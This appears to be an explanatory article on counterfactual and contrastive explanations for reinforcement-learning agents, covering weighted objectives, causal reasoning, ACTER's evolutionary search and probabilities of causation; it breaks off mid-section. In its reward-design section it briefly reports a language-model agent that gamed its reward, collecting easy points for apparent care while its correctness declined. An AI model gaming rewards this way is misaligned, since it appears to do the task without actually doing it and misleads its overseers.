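# Counterfactual explanations of autonomous agents' decisions, and how to find the objective trade-off that mattered

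## Decisions, outcomes and weighted objectives

A counterfactual explanation explains an event by describing what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if the driver had braked a second earlier, the car would have stopped in time. Researchers now try to produce such explanations for autonomous agents, which are robots, vehicles and programs that act without a person choosing each step. After a bad outcome, people usually want to know which decision would have avoided it and what balance of objectives, such as safety against speed, led the agent to decide as it did.

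Most of this work belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, the study of how to make sense of agents that learned their behaviour by trial and error. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers, found no agreed way of classifying them, and noted that counterfactual methods are still under-represented. Authors also use different terms, so a few need defining first.

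### Agents, states and action values

An agent is a system that chooses actions one after another to pursue objectives. A state is the situation in which the agent makes one decision. For a robot, the state is roughly its position, speed and sensor readings. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It may specify a single action or give each action a probability.

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward at each step, and training adjusts its policy to increase the total. Rewards further in the future often count for less, so the total from the present step onward is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. The action value, written Q(s,a), is the total the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards. Many agents take the action with the highest value.

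Q(s,a) is an average over possible futures, so a well-chosen action can still end badly. Agents usually have to estimate this average, and the estimate can be wrong.

Engineers who work on planning and control tend to describe an agent's objective as a cost to minimize, while reinforcement learning researchers describe it as a reward to maximize. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares the terms used in several fields and shows that they differ mostly by a minus sign.

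In an invented example, a delivery robot nears a blind crossing, where it cannot see who is coming from the side. It can keep its speed, slow down, or stop and look. Its designers treat a collision as equal to 200 seconds of delay, so the expected penalty for an action, in seconds, is its delay plus 200 times its chance of a collision.

| Action | Delay | Chance of collision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
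| Keep speed | 0 s | 0.02 | 0 + 200 × 0.02 = 4.0 |
| Slow | 4 s | 0.005 | 4 + 200 × 0.005 = 5.0 |
| Stop and look | 12 s | 0.001 | 12 + 200 × 0.001 = 12.2 |

Keeping speed has the lowest cost. The robot keeps its speed and hits someone.

### Many objectives, one score

The robot has two objectives, little delay and few collisions. An objective is one thing that the designers want the agent to achieve or avoid, and a weight is the number that says how much one objective counts against the others. The usual way to combine them is to multiply and add:

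score = w₁ × objective₁ + w₂ × objective₂ + …

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) formalize this in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. A policy has a vector of values **V**, with one entry per objective, and a linear utility function turns the vector into a single number, u(**V**) = **w**ᵀ**V**. They require the weights **w** to be positive and to sum to 1. The robot's weights, 1 for a second of delay and 200 for a collision, sum to 201. Dividing both by 201 meets the requirement without changing the ranking of the actions, which depends only on the ratio of the weights.

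Weighted sums are widely used in this area. In driving, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that most studies use them to combine safety, efficiency, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. For language models with several rewards, *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the weighted sum "the dominant practical workaround". *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that even a method that maximises a single objective subject to limits on the others amounts in practice to a weighted sum whose weights shift during training. One exception is the driving system CaRL, which rewards mainly route completion and handles infractions by ending the episode or multiplying the reward by a factor below one.

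The weights sometimes reflect what the designers care about. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that draws up nurses' schedules and incurs a penalty for each broken rule. Splitting a nurse's days off adds 3 points. Leaving a shift short adds 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, because short staffing threatens the hospital more.

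Often, though, designers choose the weights for practical reasons. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trains tool-using language models on a five-part weighted sum, with weights of 0.5 each for validity and coverage and between 0.1 and 0.2 for the other three parts. The smaller weights are meant to avoid discouraging exploration early in training, not to reflect how much anyone values efficiency. In driving, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes the lack of an intuitive guide to help designers find the right balance. Knox and colleagues asked research groups how they had designed their published driving rewards. All eight groups that answered had written down a linear sum, then adjusted its weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably.

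Weights that arise like this can imply trade-offs nobody would defend. Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which the car drives well but crashes halfway with one in which it never leaves its parking place. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine published reward functions for which they could calculate totals. The sample is small and dates from 2021, so it is poor evidence about current systems, but it shows that people can write a formula without noticing a trade-off it contains. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar problem in a language-model agent, which was rewarded for correct answers and, separately, for signs of care such as grounding its claims and avoiding redundant steps. The points for good behaviour were easier to earn, and because the rewards were added together, the agent could collect them while correctness declined.

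Combining the objectives into one score also makes a single decision harder to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has run into a vase. Asked why it did not swerve, a robot with one overall score can report only that swerving had a value lower by 3.451. If it kept the objectives separate, it could report that swerving would have cut the chance of breaking the vase to almost nothing but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then question the prediction and the weights separately, which a single score does not allow. The robot may have overestimated the danger to the dog, or its estimate may have been right but its weights wrong, because saving the vase was worth a small risk of a harmless bump.

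### "Why this rather than that?"

The owner's question about the vase contains an alternative. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that nearly all why-questions have the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, the alternative with which the questioner compares it. Questioners often leave the foil unstated. Miller retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who, when a journalist asked why he robbed banks, supposedly replied that that is where the money is. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

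An explanation is contrastive if it explains why P happened rather than some alternative Q, called the foil. Miller builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, under which the explanation must include a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. This makes explanations shorter. Suppose a program labels a picture "crow" and someone asks why it didn't choose "magpie". The beak, feathers and feet are all reasons for "crow", but a magpie has them too, so the useful answer is the magpie's white colouring. Miller also separates "rather than" questions from "but" questions. A "rather than" question compares an event with one that never happened, as in "Why did the robot keep its speed rather than slow down?" If someone asks "Why did it keep its speed today but slow down yesterday?", both events are real, and the answer may be a difference between the two days.

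People ask robots contrastive questions. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) cites several studies in which people's questions about plans took this form.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened, and it needs stronger support than ordinary statistics can give. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). Association concerns what observing *x* tells us about *y*, P(y|x). Intervention concerns what happens to *y* if we set *x* ourselves, P(y|do(x)). Counterfactuals concern what *y* would have been under *x*, given that we actually saw x′ and y′, P(y_x|x′,y′).

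*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where the treatment with the higher observed recovery rate would cure fewer patients if everyone received it. Each patient has an age score *u*, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth, those with *u* of 0.8 or more, and treatment 1 to everyone else. Under treatment 0, a patient recovers if *u* is below 0.4. Under treatment 1, the threshold is a little lower, taken here as 0.3.

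When treatments are assigned regardless of age, 40% of patients recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. In the records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 do. Treatment 1 looks far better in the records because the physicians gave treatment 0 only to patients too old to recover on either treatment.

The same model can also be used to answer a question at the level of imagining, such as whether treatment 0 would have worked for a patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover. This patient's *u* must lie between 0.3 and 0.8, and treatment 0 would have helped only if *u* is below 0.4. The interval from 0.3 to 0.4 is a fifth of that range, so the chance is 20%. The experimental figure of 40% would be wrong for this patient, because the failure of treatment 1 is evidence about the patient's *u*.

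Pearl argues that experiments alone cannot answer questions at this level, because nobody can take people who have already had a drug and observe how they would have done without it. Answering them requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each event as a function of its causes and a chance term. In the clinic, the chance term is *u*. Pearl notes that civil courts make the same kind of comparison when they apply the "but for" test, under which a defendant is liable if the injury would probably not have occurred without the defendant's act.

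Accident records from the blind crossing would show how often robots that slow down hit people. Slowing might look dangerous in these records if robots slow mainly when the crossing is busy. A trial that assigned speeds at random would remove that distortion and give the collision rate for slowing in general. The question of whether slowing would have spared this person on this occasion belongs to the level of imagining.

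Contrastive and counterfactual explanations overlap heavily. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, treats contrastive explanations as typically counterfactual. *D'BEAST* (2026), a study of driving agents, asks the contrastive question of why the agent chose action A rather than action B. Its answer is counterfactual because it identifies the smallest group of logged bad experiences, among the candidates searched, without which A would no longer have been the agent's top choice. The two ideas differ in that a contrast picks out which alternative the answer must address, while a counterfactual is a claim that one thing depended on another. For example, "Slowing would have taken four seconds longer" addresses an alternative but doesn't identify what would have changed the robot's choice or saved the pedestrian.

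The word "counterfactual" also has a narrower use in machine learning, which causes confusion. There it usually means, as *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) puts it, the "closest" alternative input that yields a different outcome, and that outcome is the system's own decision. For example, when a bank's program refuses a loan, the applicant learns which change to the application would have led to approval. In a "but for" inquiry, the decision is instead the possible cause, and the outcome is the harm that followed.

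Counterfactuals about an agent can vary more than its input. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) lists five things that can vary: the features of the state, the agent's goal, its preference among objectives, outside events, and social expectations. Changing any of them might alter a single action, a plan or the entire policy, which makes fifteen kinds of counterfactual.

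### Three questions about one accident

Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a car that fails to slow down in a critical state (one where the choice of action greatly changes the expected result) and runs into the vehicle ahead. Their explanation is that if the car had preferred safety over speed, it would have slowed and avoided the accident. This explanation contains answers to three separate questions, and each answer needs its own evidence.

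**Which decision would have avoided the outcome?** The answer depends on facts about the world, such as braking distances and what the other people on the road would have done, and not on the agent's weights. Investigators need a simulator or a causal model to find it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) addresses this question by looking for a minimal set of elements whose change alters the result of a failing run.

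**Which objective made the agent prefer what it did?** The evidence is the agent's own valuation when it chose, before the outcome was known. The question applies equally when nothing went wrong. Merhout and Inclezan's scheduler gives answers of this type in the form "had it not, undesirable event X would have occurred", where X is a penalty that the alternative would have incurred.

**Which change of weights would have changed the choice?** This question is about a hypothetical version of the same agent with different weights. The answer is the switching weight, the weight at which the agent's preferred action changes.

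Suppose the person at the crossing had stepped out directly in front of the robot. With a heavier weight on collisions, the robot might have slowed down and still hit the person. It would then be correct to say that the heavier weight would have changed the robot's decision, but wrong to say that it would have prevented the accident.

Or suppose the true chance of a collision was 0.2 and the robot had estimated 0.02. Some heavier weight on collisions would still have changed its choice, but the existing weights may have been sensible, and the place to check would be the robot's sensors or predictions. An engineer who learned that delay tipped the decision still would not know whether the weights or the estimate was at fault, how much a weight would have to change, or whether the robot would then slow down or stop.

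There may be no set of positive weights that would have prevented the accident. This happens when the only action that would have prevented it looked worse at the time, on every objective, than the action the agent took.

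## Searching for the decision that would have avoided the outcome

To find a decision that would have avoided a bad outcome, an investigator changes what the agent did at some earlier point and reruns events from there in a simulator. If the outcome no longer happens, the change is a candidate explanation. Many candidates are useless. For example, keeping the delivery robot in its depot would have prevented the collision, but the robot would not have made its delivery.

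Saulières found only six works that compare what an agent did with a counterfactual sequence of actions. In two, the user proposes the alternative, and in three, a program searches for it. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) describes one such search in detail, from defining failure to ranking the alternatives.

### Defining failure

ACTER starts from a failure function F(s), which equals 1 if the state *s* counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. Someone has to write this function before the search begins. A developer may define failure as a collision, while a passenger may define it as driving too fast or wasting fuel.

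Several other methods look for a higher total reward instead, which can give a different answer. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward for a version of the highway simulator on which Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER. At each step the car earns up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping right, and it loses 1 for a collision. A car that drives one more step at top speed and then has the same crash earns at least 0.4 more. A search for higher reward would count that run as an improvement, although a test for collisions would reject it.

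A stricter test can also attribute the outcome to a different decision. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) looks for the fewest changed actions that would have raised the expected reward to a chosen threshold. In one example, an agent crossing a grid walks into a fire. If the search may change only one action, it changes the second move and sends the agent back towards the start. Most of the resulting paths avoid the fire, but none reach the goal. If it may change two, it alters the move that led into the fire, and over 60% of the paths reach the goal.

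### Why changing the scene is not enough

Some explanations change the situation rather than the agent's actions. They present a counterfactual state, a situation similar to the real one in which the agent would have acted differently or the failure would not have occurred. Such an explanation can be true but impossible to act on, because the agent could not have reached that state. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a car that runs into another vehicle. The car would have avoided the crash if it had been in the left or right lane, but it could not have moved into the left lane because another vehicle was there.

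The sentence about the right lane describes a place the car could have reached, but not when it should have changed lanes. ACTER therefore returns a sequence of actions that starts from a state the agent was actually in. If the simulator is accurate, the agent could have reached every state that follows.

### How far back to look

From the failed state x_n, ACTER goes back *k* steps and looks for a different sequence of *k* actions from there. Gajcin and Dusparic set *k* to five for highway driving and ten for growing a tomato plant. They note that a medical case might require going back months or years.

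A longer horizon gives the agent more chances to avoid the outcome, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. If the delivery robot chooses among its three actions once a second, five steps allow 3⁵ = 243 sequences. The highway car has five actions (change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on), so five steps allow 3,125. In the tomato task, the agent can either harvest or give between 1 and 10 litres of water. Counting only whole litres, that makes 11 actions, and ten steps allow about 26 billion sequences.

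The investigator must also decide what the agent does after the changed step. ACTER keeps every unchanged action as recorded, even though the agent might have chosen differently in its new position. In other work that Saulières describes, the program carries out the user's proposed actions and then returns control to the agent's policy. Keeping the recorded actions isolates the effect of the change, while returning control to the policy is better for predicting what this agent would have done next.

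### What makes an alternative useful

ACTER's one firm requirement is validity, which means that the new sequence must end in a non-failure state when run under the same chance events as the original. Checking this requires a simulator that can reproduce those events, or a structural causal model.

Gajcin and Dusparic's requirement, as written, covers only the state at the end of the sequence. A robot that slows down reaches the crossing later, so it may pass the test only because it hasn't arrived by the time of the original collision. It could still hit someone two seconds later. Running the simulation for a while longer would catch such cases.

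Among the valid sequences, ACTER pursues four further aims:

- **Proximity:** the new actions should be close to the old ones. For discrete actions, which come from a fixed list, the measure is the share of actions that differ. For continuous actions, such as a dose, it is the average size of the difference.
- **Sparsity:** few actions should differ.
- **Recency:** the changes should come late, because people who imagine a different outcome tend to alter the most recent events.
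- **Robustness to chance:** the sequence should still avoid failure if the weather or the other drivers behave differently. Gajcin and Dusparic call this "stochastic uncertainty", although a high score is good.

With discrete actions, proximity and sparsity measure the same thing, and their scores in the highway results are identical. The printed recency formula needs a correction because it gives any single change the same score, 2/(k(k+1)), where k is the horizon, no matter when the change occurs. The reported scores for single changes vary, so the calculation probably also multiplied by the number of steps back from the failure. If so, with a horizon of five, a change *i* steps before the failure scores i/15, and lower is better.

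Invented figures for the delivery robot illustrate how the aims conflict. In the recorded sequence, the robot keeps its speed five times. The last column gives the share of simulated crossings without a collision when people's movements vary at random.

| Change to the robot's actions | Spares this person? | Actions changed | Recency score | Crossings without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
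| Slow, 1 step before | No | 1 | 0.07 | 98.2% |
| Stop, 2 steps before | Yes | 1 | 0.13 | 99.0% |
| Slow, 4 steps before | Yes | 1 | 0.27 | 99.5% |
| Slow, 5 steps before | Yes | 1 | 0.33 | 99.5% |
| Slow, 4 steps before, then stop, 2 steps before | Yes | 2 | 0.40 | 99.9% |

Slowing one step before the collision fails the validity test. Slowing five steps before is less recent than slowing four steps before and no better on any other aim, so it is ruled out. The other three are Pareto-optimal, meaning none can be improved on one aim without getting worse on another. Stopping late is the most recent change, slowing and then stopping is the most robust, and slowing once is in between.

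As the first row shows, keeping speed would have avoided a collision at 98% of crossings, so a robustness score of 99.5% is a smaller gain than it looks.

### The evolutionary search

The search could combine the four aims into one weighted score, but then someone would have to choose the weights, and each run would return a single answer. ACTER uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the aims separate and returns a set of answers. It works as follows:

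1. Make a starting population by applying random changes to the original sequence.
2. Create new sequences by selecting good ones, combining parts of them, and altering some actions at random.
3. Pool the old and new sequences and sort them into ranks. The top rank holds the valid sequences that no other valid sequence beats, in the sense that slowing four steps before beats slowing five steps before. Each lower rank holds the best of what remains.
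4. Fill the next population from the top rank downwards. If only part of a rank fits, prefer sequences whose scores differ most from the others, so that the answers stay varied.
5. Repeat for a set number of generations.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on 247 episodes in which a driving policy had crashed. It found a sequence of actions that avoided the crash in 89% of them. They compared it with five methods that each flag one past action as important. Those methods don't propose replacements, so the researchers tried random alternatives to the flagged action and kept any that avoided the crash.

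The last column below converts the average recency scores into steps, using the corrected formula.

| Which action the method changes | Crashes avoided | Average steps before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| The one the agent was most certain about | 15% | 1.4 |
| The one at a low point in reward | 20% | 1.8 |
| The one with the largest gap in action values | 23% | 2.7 |
| The one at a high point in the state's estimated value | 44% | 4.7 |
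| The one the agent was least certain about | 53% | 3.8 |

The methods that changed an earlier action avoided more crashes. The averages cover only the successful changes, and the methods differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests many of these crashes were hard to avoid in the last two or three steps. ACTER could change early actions as well as late ones, and several at once, which probably explains much of its lead. It changed 1.5 of the five actions on average. The 53% also shows that a single change was enough to avoid at least half of the crashes.

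ACTER's sequences scored 0.85 for robustness, against 0.61 to 0.76 for the other methods. This comparison is weaker than it appears, because each method's average covers only the crashes it avoided. The results table also gives no score for the original sequences, so it's unclear how many of those would have avoided a crash with different traffic.

In the tomato task, the plant died in 62 episodes, and ACTER found a way to save it in all of them. Two of the single-action methods did so in at least 90% of the episodes, because harvesting earlier was often enough. But the robustness score was 0.0 for every method that found any answer, including ACTER. This would mean that advice that saved the plant in the recorded weather never saved it in any other weather. That seems unlikely for a remedy as simple as harvesting sooner, so the measurement may be faulty.

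### The crashes without an answer

ACTER found no escape for the remaining 11% of highway crashes (about 27). There may have been none within five steps, or the search may have missed one. The reported results don't distinguish these cases, and an evolutionary algorithm isn't guaranteed to find an answer that exists.

ACTER could quite possibly have missed a sequence that avoids the crash. With a population of 50 and five generations, it tried at most about 300 sequences per crash, under a tenth of the 3,125 available. Trying every sequence for all 27 crashes would take roughly 84,000 short simulations and would show which crashes could have been avoided within five steps. The agent may still be at fault for any others, because an earlier decision may have made them unavoidable.

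Trying every sequence of actions soon becomes impossible in larger problems, but some search methods can still guarantee the best answer. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, look for the sequence with the highest reward that changes at most a set number of actions. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) handles problems with a finite number of states by adding to each state a count of the changes made so far, which turns the search into an ordinary planning problem. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard when states are continuous, as with a patient's vital signs, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

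Their own method uses A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising partial sequences first. When it finishes, it returns the best sequence under the causal model, provided that small differences in the state lead only to small differences in later states and in the reward. This assumption seems reasonable for vital signs but fits collisions less well, since a centimetre can separate a near miss from a crash that carries a large penalty.

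*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a direct measure of whether a failure was avoidable. The method reconstructs the physical situation from what happened, including hidden properties such as mass and friction, and searches for the action that would have earned the most reward. The regret is that reward minus what the robot actually earned, so zero regret means no action would have done better. The paper describes how to test the idea but reports no results. If the search misses the best action, the measured regret will be too low, which is the same problem as the missing 11%.

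### Speed and plausibility in a 2026 comparison

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four methods on a simulated bike-sharing network, where an agent moves bikes among five stations to prevent shortages. The study does not test ACTER, and its four methods find a similar state in which the agent would have chosen another action, rather than a way to avoid a failure. It is still useful here because it compares generating a state with searching for one that the agent could have reached.

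| Method | How it finds the counterfactual state | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | A neural network generates it | Under 0.001 s | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER-HTS | Tree search over action sequences | 191 s | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | NSGA-II over future actions | 35 s | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | NSGA-II over past actions | 71 s | 100% | 59% |

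All four methods found an answer for 99% of the 100 states tested. Once trained, GANterfactual-RL answers almost instantly, but training took more than half a day, and 18% of the states it generated broke basic rules, for example by giving a station more bikes than it can hold. The three RACCER methods avoid this problem because they only consider states the simulator can reach, but they are much slower.

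RACCER-Rewind is the method most similar to ACTER, since both use the same algorithm to change the agent's past actions. Waiting about a minute for an explanation hardly matters in an accident investigation, but it would be too long for a passenger who wants to know why the car has just braked. Gajcin and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty with generated states is making them plausible, and that the search methods struggle to scale to real-world systems.

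### Changing the policy instead of one episode

Sometimes the fault lies in a pattern of decisions rather than in any single episode. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. The song is a fine choice on any one occasion, but the service picks it too often. Replacing one action wouldn't explain this fault, so an investigator has to look at the policy.

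Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, search for the smallest change to a policy that would bring its average result to a chosen level. Their method, COUNTERPOL, minimizes

|J(π) − R_target| + c · D_KL(π₀‖π)

Here J(π) is the average total reward of the new policy π, R_target is the desired reward, and π₀ is the original policy. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and *c* is the weight given to that distance.

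The algorithm runs the policy for several episodes to estimate J. If the result is close enough to the target, it stops. Otherwise, it adjusts the policy slightly and tries again. The distance penalty tends to keep the policy too close to its starting point to reach a distant target, so the algorithm replaces π₀ with the current policy every few updates. The penalty then measures distance from a recent version of the policy, so the final policy may not be the smallest possible change from the original.

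The method produces policies that score close to their targets. Deshmukh and colleagues started with a policy that balanced a pole on a moving cart and scored 235.6 on average. They set targets of 50, 250 and 450, and the new policies averaged 48.6, 245.0 and 450.6. In a simulated moon landing, a policy that averaged 50 dropped quickly after the halfway point and landed near the right-hand flag. The version with a target of 100 descended evenly and landed further left, and the version with a target of 150 also slowed down before touching the ground.

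The search produces a whole new policy. Rachum and colleagues point out that someone must compare it with the old one to learn anything from it, and that there may be several equally small changes. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if the target is the highest possible reward, their procedure is equivalent to a standard training method that keeps each update close to the previous policy, so the explanation is just a better-trained agent.

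The delivery robot shows how much the distance measure matters. Suppose it keeps its speed at every blind crossing, with a 2% chance of collision, and the target is 1%. It could slow at two-thirds of crossings (⅓ × 0.02 + ⅔ × 0.005 = 0.01) or stop at about 53% of them (0.47 × 0.02 + 0.53 × 0.001 ≈ 0.01). For a robot that always kept its speed, the divergence is −ln of the new probability of keeping speed, which is 1.10 for slowing and 0.75 for stopping. Stopping is therefore the smaller change by COUNTERPOL's measure, even though slowing seems milder, because the measure depends on how often the robot departs from its old action and not on how different the new action is.

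Neither policy shows which decision would have kept the robot from hitting the person. A robot that slows at two-thirds of crossings might still have kept its speed at this one. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes a variant by Kobialka and colleagues that looks for the smallest change of strategy that makes reaching a desirable state highly probable. This comes closer to avoiding a defined failure than raising an average score does, but it still concerns what usually happens.

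### Actions that vary in size

Counting changed actions works poorly for an insulin dose or an engine's throttle, where a tiny adjustment would count as much as a huge one. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the relative size of each change:

D = Σ |a − a′| / (|a| + δ)

The original action is *a*, the new one is *a′*, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Raising a dose from 0.03 to 0.06 units adds about 1 to the distance, while raising it from 1.00 to 1.03 adds about 0.03. If the original dose was zero, the distance depends almost entirely on the analyst's choice of δ.

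Dong and colleagues train a new policy to maximize the total reward minus a multiple of this distance. One policy can then supply alternatives for a whole set of recorded runs. In their example, an hour of glucose control earns a reward of 12.8, and slightly different doses, at a distance of 1.13, would have earned 13.7. The user can also rule out changes in certain states, for instance by fixing the dose at a prescribed 0.03 units whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL. The policy receives the distance penalty only at the end of each run, and Dong notes in AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) that this may give training too little feedback in long tasks.

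In a simulated moon landing, the method found a better run than the recorded one in 81% to 82% of cases. Rerunning the old policy did so in 50% to 61%. That baseline is high because any increase in reward, however small, counted as success, and the method did not hold chance events fixed. Some of the improvements may therefore reflect better luck rather than better decisions. A more restricted version, which had to use a fixed command in some states, succeeded in only 31% to 42% of cases, fewer than the rerun.

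### The closest alternative, and how many to report

ACTER accepts a sequence if it avoids the failure, regardless of whether other sequences also avoid it. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) sets a stricter standard for calling something a cause. An event C caused an outcome E if the paths without C that are closest to the actual path all avoid E.

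Under this definition, whether a choice counts as a cause can depend on the distance measure. Suppose slowing would have spared the person at the crossing, but if the robot had stopped, a cyclist would have hit it. If distance means the number of changed actions, slowing and stopping are equally close to keeping speed. Stopping still ends in a collision, so keeping speed does not count as the cause of a collision. If distance means the change in speed, slowing is closer, and keeping speed does count because slowing avoids a collision.

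An investigator assigning responsibility has reason to apply the stricter standard and to justify the distance measure. One reliable alternative may be enough for someone trying to prevent the next accident, but several give more choice. A passenger in a hurry, for example, might prefer changing lanes to slowing down. ACTER found an average of 2.36 sequences per crash, compared with 1.23 to 1.72 for the single-action methods. However, people in ACTER's user study who saw such sequences became no better at correcting crashes than people who saw only which action to change.

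Allowing several attempts also helps when a learned model proposes the alternative, because its first suggestion is often wrong. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) tests this with tasks such as finding the heading that would have brought a boat to its mooring in the current it met. In replays of the same event, a model that took account of what had happened chose a successful command in 35% to 69% of cases. A planner given the true dynamics but not the outcome succeeded in only 14% to 23%, because it could not infer the disturbance. Two more attempts at the same event raised the model's success rate to between 51% and 97%.

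## Holding chance fixed when the past is rerun

Slowing cuts the delivery robot's chance of a collision from 2% to 0.5%, so it is safer on average. But these figures don't show whether slowing would have prevented this particular collision. Pearl calls the level of reasoning needed to answer that question imagining.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, ask the same kind of question about a braking car: "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" To answer it, an investigator must rerun the event under the same chance conditions. ACTER's validity test keeps those conditions fixed, while its robustness score is calculated from reruns with newly drawn ones.

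### Infer, change, recompute

A structural causal model allows such a rerun because it separates chance from the agent's action. For a sequence of decisions, it gives each new state as

s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, u_t)

The chance term u_t stands for everything that affects the next state apart from the present state and the action, such as a gust of wind or the moment a pedestrian sets off. The rerun has three steps:

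1. **Infer:** work out which values of the chance terms fit the recorded events.
2. **Change:** replace the action and leave the chance terms alone.
3. **Recompute:** use the equations to find what would have followed.

Suppose collisions at the blind crossing depend on how much room people leave when they step out. Let *u* rank these encounters by room, from 0 for the least to 1 for the most. At full speed, the robot hits someone if *u* is below 0.02. A slower robot needs less room to stop, so it hits someone only if *u* is below 0.005. The recorded collision happened at full speed, so *u* was between 0 and 0.02. The slower robot would still have hit the person in a quarter of that range, so slowing would have prevented the collision with probability 0.75.

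Suppose instead that collisions depend on timing. The person steps out without looking, and the robot hits them if it is passing at that moment. If the robot had slowed, it would have arrived four seconds later, after this person had crossed, although it might have met someone else. In this model, slowing would certainly have prevented the recorded collision.

Both models fit the robot's collision rates exactly, as these counts for 10,000 crossings show:

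| What would happen at the crossing | If room matters | If timing matters |
|---|---|---|
| Collision at either speed | 50 | 0 |
| Collision only at full speed | 150 | 200 |
| Collision only when slowing | 0 | 50 |
| No collision at either speed | 9,800 | 9,750 |
| **Chance that slowing would have prevented a full-speed collision** | **150/200 = 0.75** | **200/200 = 1** |

### Why more crossings would not settle it

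Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this chance the probability of necessity. They prove that it can't be lower than

(0.02 − 0.005) / 0.02 = 0.75

and that nothing in the two collision rates keeps it below 1. The lower end applies if every collision that happens when slowing would also happen at full speed. The upper end applies if no crossing would end in a collision at both speeds.

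A million more crossings would give more precise collision rates but would not narrow this range, because each crossing happens at only one speed.

The range may still be narrow enough to be useful. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned responsibility when an exposure more than doubles a risk, because the probability of necessity must then exceed one half. Full speed quadruples the risk here, so slowing would more likely than not have spared the person.

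This calculation assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the robot's speed and the danger. If robots slow mainly at busy crossings, accident records alone place no limits on the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl show that combining the records with an experiment can provide such limits.

Measured characteristics of the cases can also narrow the bounds, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose a cyclist follows closely behind the robot at 1,000 of the 10,000 crossings. At those crossings, keeping speed would cause 10 collisions and slowing would cause 40. At the other 9,000, keeping speed would cause 190 and slowing would cause 10. If the log shows that no cyclist was there, the range becomes 180/190 to 1, or about 0.95 to 1. If a cyclist was there, it becomes 0 to 1, and the investigator can say almost nothing. Averaged over all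 full-speed collisions, the range narrows to between 0.9 and 1. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such ranges by adding partial knowledge of what causes what.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues against holding chance fixed when a process is truly random, because its outcome under one action carries no information about what another action would have produced. On this view, the investigator should draw chance again, which gives slowing a 0.995 probability of avoiding a collision. Beckers accepts that chance should stay fixed when it only stands for unknown facts. The crossing seems to be mostly this kind of case, since the person was already walking towards it before the robot chose its speed.

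### Gumbel-max and counterfactual stability

With more than two possible outcomes, causal models can disagree in stranger ways. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability under the actual action | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
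| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

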